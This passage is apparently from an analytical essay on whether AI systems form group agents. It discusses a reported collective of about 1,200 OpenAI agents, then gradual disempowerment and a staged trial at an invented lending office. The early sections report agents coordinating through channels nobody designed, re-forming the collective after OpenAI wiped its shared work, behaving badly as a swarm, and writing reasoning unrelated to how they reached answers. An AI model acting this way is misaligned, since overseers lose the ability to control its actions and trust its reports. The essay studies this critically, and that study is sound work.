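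Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, notes that the reasoning a model writes down is sometimes unrelated to how it reached its answer. Grinbaum accepts this and treats these quotations only as a record of the reasons the agents gave. We also don't know how typical the quotations are, because the investigators relied heavily on AI systems to analyse about 1,300 long transcripts, and those systems sometimes missed evidence or confidently got things wrong.

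### Grinbaum's reading

Grinbaum finds four features that make the collective more than a large number of agents. It was emergent, since nobody had created it as a higher-level agent. It was persistent, because its projects and conventions survived as members came and went. It was a single collective with different roles inside it. And it was normatively effective, meaning members treated what came from it as a reason to act. Some members disobeyed, but even they might first consider what the collective wanted.

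The agents created an order by dealing with one another, and that order then constrained them as if it came from outside. Grinbaum calls this self-transcendence. To explain what one agent did, we would need to know the promises, assignments and conventions it encountered, as well as the task OpenAI gave it.

But Grinbaum does not claim that the collective met the usual conditions for group agency. Its membership kept changing and had no clear limits. It had no unified way of making decisions and no procedure through which anyone could hold it responsible. These gaps matter for List and Pettit's view, because a group without a settled way of forming judgments can hardly keep them consistent, and for Pettit's test, because no one could make a promise on behalf of all 1,200.

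Grinbaum compares the collective's independence to that of queues and markets, which also constrain the people in them. The comparison is apt, but it shows that the four features are far from agency. A queue doesn't want anything, even though it survives while everyone in it changes and people treat their place in it as a reason to wait.

Grinbaum also explains why people are tempted to say more. In an ancient Jewish story, two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon to carry out a forbidden plan together, because their leader fears that he alone will be punished. Their joint action clearly begins with the oath. Investigators found no such moment in the agents' records, where the order grew out of thousands of small requests, replies and assignments. Yet news reports soon described a "swarm" or a "hive mind" that had acted as one. Grinbaum worries that if people focus on the collective,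 they will pay less attention to those who designed and supervised the test.

### Many similar agents with similar aims

On a simpler account, the agents cooperated because they were nearly identical and had the same problem. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* describes them as "one model, run 1,200 times". About 95% of the agents involved were running the same internal OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set that no model had solved. If one agent thought of asking for help, many others probably would too.

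They may also have been disposed to help when asked. Will Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that OpenAI thinks its training was partly responsible. It had trained models to work as subagents, which take instructions from another agent, and this may have taught them to defer. An attempt to reproduce the incident, *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), supports this explanation. Agents asked others for help much more often when researchers told them they had been trained to collaborate effectively. The researchers call this crude evidence, because a sentence in an agent's instructions is not the same as training.

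This account can explain some of the facts that seem to favour a group agent. OpenAI once wiped out the agents' shared work without noticing it, and agents later re-established the collective. As with the traffic jam, the causes were still there, since the same kind of agents faced the same kind of problem, so the collective's return need not show a determination to survive. The sacrifices are also less puzzling, because an agent that expects to fail anyway gives up little by helping others. Axios quotes one agent that reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

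But similarity doesn't explain everything. The agents had different tasks, and copies of one model took on different roles. The naming game also showed that a group of copies can have a bias that no copy shows on its first turn. To predict how the agents would divide the work, or which conventions they would adopt, we would have to study how they interacted.

Even so, this is better evidence for an emergent capability than for an emergent goal. Anderson says the agents used one another's discoveries and so may have succeeded where they would otherwise have failed. But the group kept to an aim its members already had, doing well on their test. The ten agents guessing a hidden number were similar, since their instructions already contained the group's target. Some members did put the group's needs ahead of their own tasks, but they had then adopted the group's aim as their own.

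Venkatesh Rao suggests another way to see the collective as one thing. If we treat the whole swarm as the unit, the messages between agents become something like its internal state, and its shared records become a kind of memory. But we could say the same of the notes that officers leave in a bank's files. This view shows how a group might think as a unit, but we would still need a reason to draw the boundary around the group.

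Anderson raises the possibility of a group agent when discussing why the agents behaved so badly. Contact with the others may have made each agent worse, or the swarm may itself have been an agent with worse aims than its members. These explanations overlap, but an experiment could help separate them. Researchers could take agents out of the group with their memories intact and test each one alone. If the agents still behaved badly, changes in the members could explain much of what the group did. If they behaved well alone and badly again when reunited, we would need to look more closely at how they interacted, though peer pressure could produce the same result without a group agent.

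In *Import AI 472*, Jack Clark (2026) discusses another case like the July collective, in which OpenAI agents formed an ad hoc group. Clark worries that agents that can set up their own communication channels will more easily develop harmful goals. Anderson predicts that agents with ambitious goals will be the most likely to get stuck and recruit others, so future groups will tend to have more ambitious goals. Both outcomes are plausible, but the July collective's goal stayed modest.

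### Institutions that drift away from people

The July collective had no human members. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues consider how institutions that now depend on people could stop serving them as AI takes over the work. They argue that this could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI system plotting to take power.

The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. A less obvious reason is that these institutions need people to do the work, pay taxes and staff the army, so they can't neglect people too badly. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.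 If AI did most of the work, much less money would reach people as wages, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

States that live mainly on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, so they have less need to listen to them, and they can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A state that taxed the profits of AI companies could end up in a similar position. If AI also replaced police officers and soldiers, the government would no longer have to worry about them refusing orders.

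Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make the drift hard to stop. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals. Using one institution to correct another can also backfire. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on the state while it depends less on them. So the drift could continue even if every AI system follows its instructions.

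The lending office shows how this could work on a small scale. Suppose the bank has always needed local people as loan officers. They refuse to enforce terms they think are cruel, and they resign if the office treats their neighbours badly. Nobody designed this as a safeguard, and it isn't in their job descriptions. When AI systems replace them, as in arrangement C, the bank may become harsher even if it keeps every written rule about fairness.

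### The reply from social conflict

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) thinks this account leaves out too much of society. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the drift worse but, according to Jedlička, none that slows it. In their account, people appear to slide towards disaster without serious opposition, although new technologies have often provoked conflict. Jedlička borrows a historian of warfare's comparison of technology to an open door. An invention makes something possible, but people still decide whether to use it.

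People also respond to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. In the same way, fear of losing control to AI could lead people to organise against it long before they lost control. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that is caused by the expectation of very advanced AI and might come before the AI itself.

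This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the natural course of events, but it doesn't show that opposition would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the drift and coordinate to stop it, and argue that the drift would weaken their means of doing so. A strike has little effect once a company can run without the strikers. The two positions may therefore differ mainly over timing. Jedlička's objection is strong if people resist while institutions still need them, but it becomes weaker the longer they wait.

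### Whether drift needs a group agent

The basic argument doesn't require the collective to be an agent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that arises from many agents rather than a single one. Each company may replace its staff with AI systems to keep up with competitors, and each government may do the same to keep up with its rivals. Their separate decisions could leave people with little influence, even if nobody wanted that result. The bank in the example likewise became harsher because it lost a restraint, and we need not suppose that it had come to prefer harshness.

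Kulveit and colleagues go further, saying that in the extreme case states might become "self-serving entities" that optimise for their own persistence and power. This could mean that the surviving states are those whose routines happen to keep them in power. Or it could mean that a state has survival as a goal and would find new ways to pursue it when the old ones failed. Only in the second case would the state be an agent with that goal.

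The answer affects what might stop the drift. If the drift comes only from incentives, changing them could be enough, for instance by taxing AI labour or requiring that people hold certain posts. But a group agent with a stake in the outcome might resist the change. Companies that build AI already have a reason to oppose some regulation to protect future profits, and on List's view such companies are group agents. So the drift could involve many group agents pursuing their own goals, even though the economy they make up has no goal of its own.

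The opposition that Jedlička expects would need organisation too. A trade union or a political party can also be a group agent, and may bargain with a company or a state more effectively than its members could separately.

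## How to find out what has changed in a working organisation

A bank can learn more about how AI has changed its loan office by looking at who sets and revises the goals, how often people change what the AI produces, who can stop the work, and what stays the same when members leave. It can find some of these facts in existing records, but to learn the rest it has to change something deliberately and see what happens. Job titles aren't enough to show whether AI is helping the loan officers, deciding for them or doing their jobs, let alone whether the office has a goal of its own.

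### What a bank can observe

Whoever sets the goal is the principal, so the bank should check who wrote the AI system's current instructions and who proposed each revision. Logs help, and *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* points out that they make the routines of AI agents unusually visible. But Richter and Schwabe (2025), in *There is No 'AI' in 'TEAM'! Or is there?*, describe "invisible AI", which works in the background of a team's software, so members can't easily tell which contributions came from people. And if an AI system drafts a new lending policy and the manager approves it in under a minute, the record will still name her as its author. The bank would learn more by counting how many of the AI's proposals she rejected or rewrote.

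The bank can also count how often officers change the AI's output and check whether the changes last. If an officer lowers a bakery's risk rating and the system restores the old one overnight, her correction has no lasting effect.

Software firms have some of the best data on how organisations change because they record every change to their code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of updates needed revision. So these firms did not simply approve the agents' work without checking it. But the extra revisions don't show that people had more control, because the updates might have been worse.

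A low rate of changes is harder to interpret. If the officers change only 2% of the AI's recommendations, the AI might be very good, or the officers might be approving files without reading them. The bank could find out by planting serious mistakes in twenty summaries and stopping any resulting decision before it reached a customer. Catching eighteen of the mistakes would show that the officers were reading the files, while catching only two would show that their approval was little more than a formality.

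To learn who can stop the work, the bank should run a one-day drill in which the officers switch the system off. The contract may let them do this at any time, but the drill would show whether they know how, and whether anyone can decide the waiting applications while the system is off. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a set of notes on a 2025 study of the AI company's own staff, mentions a worry that people who rely on AI may lose the technical skills needed to oversee it.

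It is difficult to observe what persists when members are replaced if those members are AI systems, because it isn't obvious what counts as replacing one. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* argues that motivation, identity and trust hold human organisations together, whereas prompts, stored memory, logs and permissions hold groups of AI agents together. If the bank installs a new model but has it follow the old instructions and notes, it has replaced much less than it would by hiring a new officer.

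### What current measures count

The best-known measure of augmentation and automation comes from Anthropic's Economic Index, which classifies how people use Claude. The March 2026 edition sorts conversations into five types (Anthropic, 2026). Directive and feedback loop conversations count as automation, while task iteration, validation and learning count as augmentation. Asking Claude to translate a document is directive. Asking it to edit an email and then to make it more casual is a feedback loop.

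These categories describe the form of a conversation and don't show who makes the decisions. If a translator gives Claude a document and then checks every line against the original, the work would count as automated because the checking happens outside the conversation. If someone exchanges a dozen messages with Claude about an investment and then does whatever it suggests, the work could count as augmented.

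The March edition found that augmentation had risen slightly on Claude's website since November 2025. The June edition, also by Anthropic (2026), gives no headline figure for the overall split and focuses more on how much Claude decides for itself. A classifier rated this autonomy from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Ratings averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a product for agents that carry out longer tasks, than in chat and Cowork, another Anthropic product. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more to Claude Code when doing the same kinds of task. When the output was a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

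Part of the gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. So a company can hand over more decisions just by giving its staff a different product, without anyone deciding that the AI has become more trustworthy. But a single prompt doesn't show that nobody checked the result, since the writer might have spent an hour correcting the blog post in another program.

Other measures concern how long agents can work without a person stepping in. In the 2025 study of Anthropic's staff, *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Claude performed about 21 actions in a row without human input, up from 10 six months earlier. Most employees said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Both figures are now old. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents could finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. *AI agents ace 79% of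 training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of one kind of complex coding task. An average across all tasks would hide that difference, so a bank would need separate figures for reading accounts, judging risk and setting terms.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) measured a whole workplace in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. By August 2026, AI agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical employees half their working week. Employees presumably leave some of it unread, so an approval at such a company doesn't prove that someone read the work.

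Agents there also spend a lot of time waiting for people. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, puts this at about 80% of the time in interactive sessions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes the same figure as the share of delays caused by waiting for a person, a much weaker claim. On either reading, the figure doesn't measure supervision, since an agent might wait three hours for someone who then clicks "approve" within seconds.

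The Korean summary also reports that Anthropic's staff deleted or reversed code written by agents about as often as code written by people. That is a reasonable sign that the agents' work is sound, but some code also stays in place because nobody looks at it again.

Google DeepMind has published a figure that more directly concerns human control. According to the news site Decrypt, the company reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In April, Google's chief executive had said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall. The 75% counts code that engineers had approved, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

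The 88% figure is useful because it shows that writing most of the code is very different from working alone. But a change counts toward it in much the same way whether a person typed one clarifying sentence or redesigned the change. Each change also counts once, whether it corrects a spelling mistake or alters how the system handles private data. And someone can steer a piece of work without having chosen its goal. At the bank, a figure of 88% would fit both officers who make the decisions themselves and officers who only answer the AI system's questions about missing paperwork.

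Layoffs are also a poor measure of substitution, because a company can give an AI system the work of someone who leaves instead of hiring a replacement. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where people reported few layoffs but reduced hiring. At Anthropic, the share of junior staff among new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, though the company was growing fast and might have wanted more experienced people anyway.

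### Augmentation in one place and automation in another

Raisch and Krakowski argue that a company can't neatly separate augmentation from automation, because each tends to lead to the other, either later or elsewhere in the organisation. They call this a paradox because managers often talk as if they could simply choose augmentation.

The lending office shows how this can happen over time. In arrangement A, officers correct the AI's summaries and make every decision. After two years, the bank has the data it needs to train a system to decide small loans: thousands of applications with the officers' corrections, decisions and reasons attached. The better the officers were at working with the AI, the easier it would be to move to arrangement B.

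An AI system can augment some people in an organisation and replace others at the same time. Suppose it now writes the summaries that three clerks used to write for loan officers. The officers still decide every loan and have better information, so an investigator who interviewed only them would report augmentation, while one who interviewed only the clerks would report substitution.

In Anthropic's March data, coding tasks were similarly moving from chat, where people tended to work through them with Claude, to more automated workflows that developers build into their own software. Someone who looked only at chat would have seen augmentation rise slightly and missed the move. It is unclear whether use became more automated overall, though, because the automated share also fell sharply in the data from developers' software.

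Automating one task can also create work for people elsewhere. Chen and Stratton found that AI agents raised coding productivity, but that firms' output did not rise as much because reviewing became a bottleneck. According to the Korean summary, "meta-work" at Anthropic, such as monitoring agents and building tools to keep track of them, rose from 10% to 22% of work. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, connects this to a view safety researchers have held since the 1980s, that automation changes the kind of work people do, not just the amount.

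A bank should therefore measure the whole office, including people who have left and posts it no longer fills. It should also repeat the measurement, because an arrangement that counts as augmentation this year may be producing data that will be used to train AI to replace staff next year.

### Verdicts on the four arrangements

The table applies the tests from the earlier views to the invented lending office. The column for D covers only the recurring pattern of lending.

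| Test | A: AI summarises, officers decide | B: AI decides small loans | C: AI holds the officers' posts | D: pattern nobody chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the AI extend a person's mind? | Arguably, if officers have their own reasons | Not for small loans | No | Doesn't explain the pattern |
| Can we trace each act to people who authorised it? | Yes | Yes | On paper | Each loan, but not the pattern |
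| Do the group's earlier judgments settle later ones? | No sign of it | No sign of it | Only if a shared procedure combines the judgments | No, nobody judged the pattern |
| Can the office give its word and keep it? | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Not about the pattern |
| Does a goal of the office predict how it adapts? | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested, but a good candidate |
| Do the members carry information jointly? | Possibly | Possibly | Less if the systems always agree | Possibly, but hard to measure |
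| Does the office reproduce as a unit? | No | No | No | No, unless the bank copies it |

The first two tests give different results for the small loans in B. The AI system isn't part of any officer's mind when it approves a loan she has never heard of, but it still acts on her authority. These results are compatible, since a broker also acts on a client's authority without being part of the client's mind.

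In C, if the manager sees only monthly totals, the bank may be able to trace a refusal to her authority and still fail Storrs-Fox's condition for blame. Good records would be enough to trace the refusal, but the bank would have to change the manager's job to meet the condition.

Pettit's test and the test about information can also give different results in C. If systems that give the same answers to the same files fill all six officers' posts, their judgments are redundant, but the office could still promise the baker a rate and honour it.

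The sharpest disagreement is over D. On the predictive view, the office could have the goal of keeping to its pattern of lending. Neither Pettit's test nor List and Pettit's theory supports this, because the office has never acknowledged or judged the pattern. Which test to use depends on what the bank wants to know. To forecast next year's loans, it needs to know whether the goal predicts the office's behaviour, but to decide whether the office has broken a promise to new businesses, it needs to know what the office has acknowledged and promised.

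Prediction and information can also lead to different conclusions about D, because the more steadily the office kept to its pattern, the less variation there would be for researchers to measure.

None of the four arrangements currently passes the reproduction test, but that test concerns selection rather than agency, so it doesn't really conflict with the other tests.

On the facts given, A is augmentation, B is delegation and C is substitution. None of these facts shows that the office is a group agent. The office in D might be one, but the recurring pattern alone doesn't establish that, because the local pressures already identified are enough to explain the pattern until a trial shows otherwise.

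### One trial, step by step

The following trial and its numbers are invented. Arrangement D has the same staffing as B, with an AI system deciding loans under $20,000 and six officers deciding the rest. The office lends $900,000 a month, of which $600,000 (two thirds) goes to short loans for shops that have borrowed before. The AI system lends $270,000 of the total, including $180,000 of these short loans, and the officers lend $630,000, including $420,000 of these loans.

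Before starting, the bank writes down which people and systems it counts as part of the office, which goal it is testing for, and what results would suggest the office doesn't have that goal. It also picks two similar offices to leave unchanged, to see whether the local economy is affecting lending everywhere. Each change lasts three months, and the bank then reverses it and waits for lending to settle.

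**One test is to change one member's goal.** Suppose the bank tells the AI system to favour new businesses, and the system then puts only $90,000 a month into short loans for returning shops. If the officers carry on as before, the bank's loans of this kind fall to $510,000 a month, or 57% of the total. This result points to delegation, because the system pursued the goal that people gave it and the old pattern was the sum of what the members did.

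If the system's loans hardly change, the bank should first check that enough new businesses applied. If they did, something other than the instruction is steering the system. That suggests substitution, especially if the officers thought they were in charge of small loans and can't explain what happened.

The third possibility is that the total returns to $600,000, which would require the officers to put $510,000 of their $630,000, or 81%, into short loans for returning shops. We would expect this if the office had the goal, but there are more ordinary explanations. Shops that the AI refused may have come back and asked the officers for larger loans. Or the officers may have noticed the change and made up for it on purpose, in which case the goal was theirs. If the mix of applications stayed the same and no member was trying to restore the share, the result favours a goal that belongs only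 to the office.

One test is to swap one member of the group. The bank moves one officer to another office and replaces her with someone of similar experience. The overall share is a crude measure here. If the departing officer had put all of her $105,000 a month into short loans for returning shops and her replacement put in half of that, the share would fall only from 67% to 61%. The bank should therefore also look at the two officers' own loans. If the departing officer's loans show the same pattern at the new office, the pattern was probably hers.

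The bank then installs a different model but keeps the old instructions and notes. Later, it restores the old model and clears its notes. If the pattern disappears only when the notes are cleared, it depended on what the system had stored, and the bank should read the notes before drawing any conclusion about the office.

Finally, the officers take over the small loans themselves for two weeks. If they can assess the applications and explain where they disagree with the system, the system is still a delegate they can remove. If the work stalls, or they can only guess what the system's output would have been, B has become substitution in practice.

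If a pattern persists through all of these swaps, it is not just one member's habit. The kind of group goal at issue has to pass this test, but the pressures on the office also stay in place throughout the swaps, so the bank still can't rule out the traffic-jam explanation.

**One way is to change the office's stated target.** Suppose head office announces that only half of the money, $450,000 a month, should go to short loans for returning shops. The manager passes this on, the officers rewrite the AI system's instructions, and the share falls to 50%. The goal has then come down a chain of people, as it should when work is delegated. This is evidence against the office being committed to its old pattern, but it doesn't prove that the office isn't a group agent, because a group agent can also accept a new target.

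If the share falls only because the AI system interpreted the target on its own and the officers approved whatever followed, the system has taken over an important part of setting the goal, which points to substitution.

If the share stays at 67%, the bank should remove the known causes of the pattern by reordering the summaries, giving the officers more time for difficult files and changing what the manager reviews. If the share then falls, those pressures were probably responsible. But if it later recovers by some new route, such as renewing old shops' loans instead of making new ones, and no member is aiming at this, the case for a group agent becomes strong. It would be stronger still if keeping to the pattern now meant the office lost something, such as the officers' bonuses.

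| Change | Points to delegation | Points to substitution | Points to a group agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system told to favour new businesses | Its loans change and the officers' do not | Its loans hardly change, and the officers can't explain why | Officers' loans make up the difference, though no member intends it |
| Members swapped | Officers can take the small loans back | Officers can't do or judge the work | Pattern survives every swap (not enough alone) |
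| Target cut to 50% | People revise the instructions and the share falls | The AI system decides what the target means | Pattern returns by a new route after its known causes are gone |

The office could give results from more than one column, since a group agent can contain delegates or AI systems that have replaced people.

### What would mislead an investigator

The way the share is measured could lead an investigator to see a group agent where there is none. If one large customer pushes the share down to 50% in January and doesn't borrow again in February, the monthly figure recovers without anyone correcting anything. An office that was keeping the quarterly average at two thirds would have to average 75% in February and March to make up for January, so the investigator should look for that overshoot. She should also check whether several members depend on the same model or summaries,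 because they may then change their decisions together without responding to one another.

She could miss a real group agent by relying on interviews. Nobody in the office knows about the pattern, so everyone could truthfully deny having such a goal. She could also miss it if the trial were too short for members to learn about the change and respond, or if the office had a different goal from the one she tested. If she replaced four officers and the AI system at once, she could destroy whatever made the office an agent and then conclude that it had never been one.

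Signatures are the most likely reason to mistake substitution for delegation. An officer can sign the file, have a contractual right to overrule the system, and be counted in a survey as having steered the decision, even if she never read the application. Officers who usually approve everything may also start reading carefully in the week of the trial because they know someone is watching. To check for this, the bank could compare how long they spent on each file before and after it announced the study.

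An investigator who counts only interventions can easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that the AI system has replaced the officers. Officers who tested the system thoroughly, set a sensible limit on its loans and review a sample each month may go weeks without changing any of its decisions. The investigator should ask them why the limit is $20,000 and what they would have to see in next month's sample to lower it.
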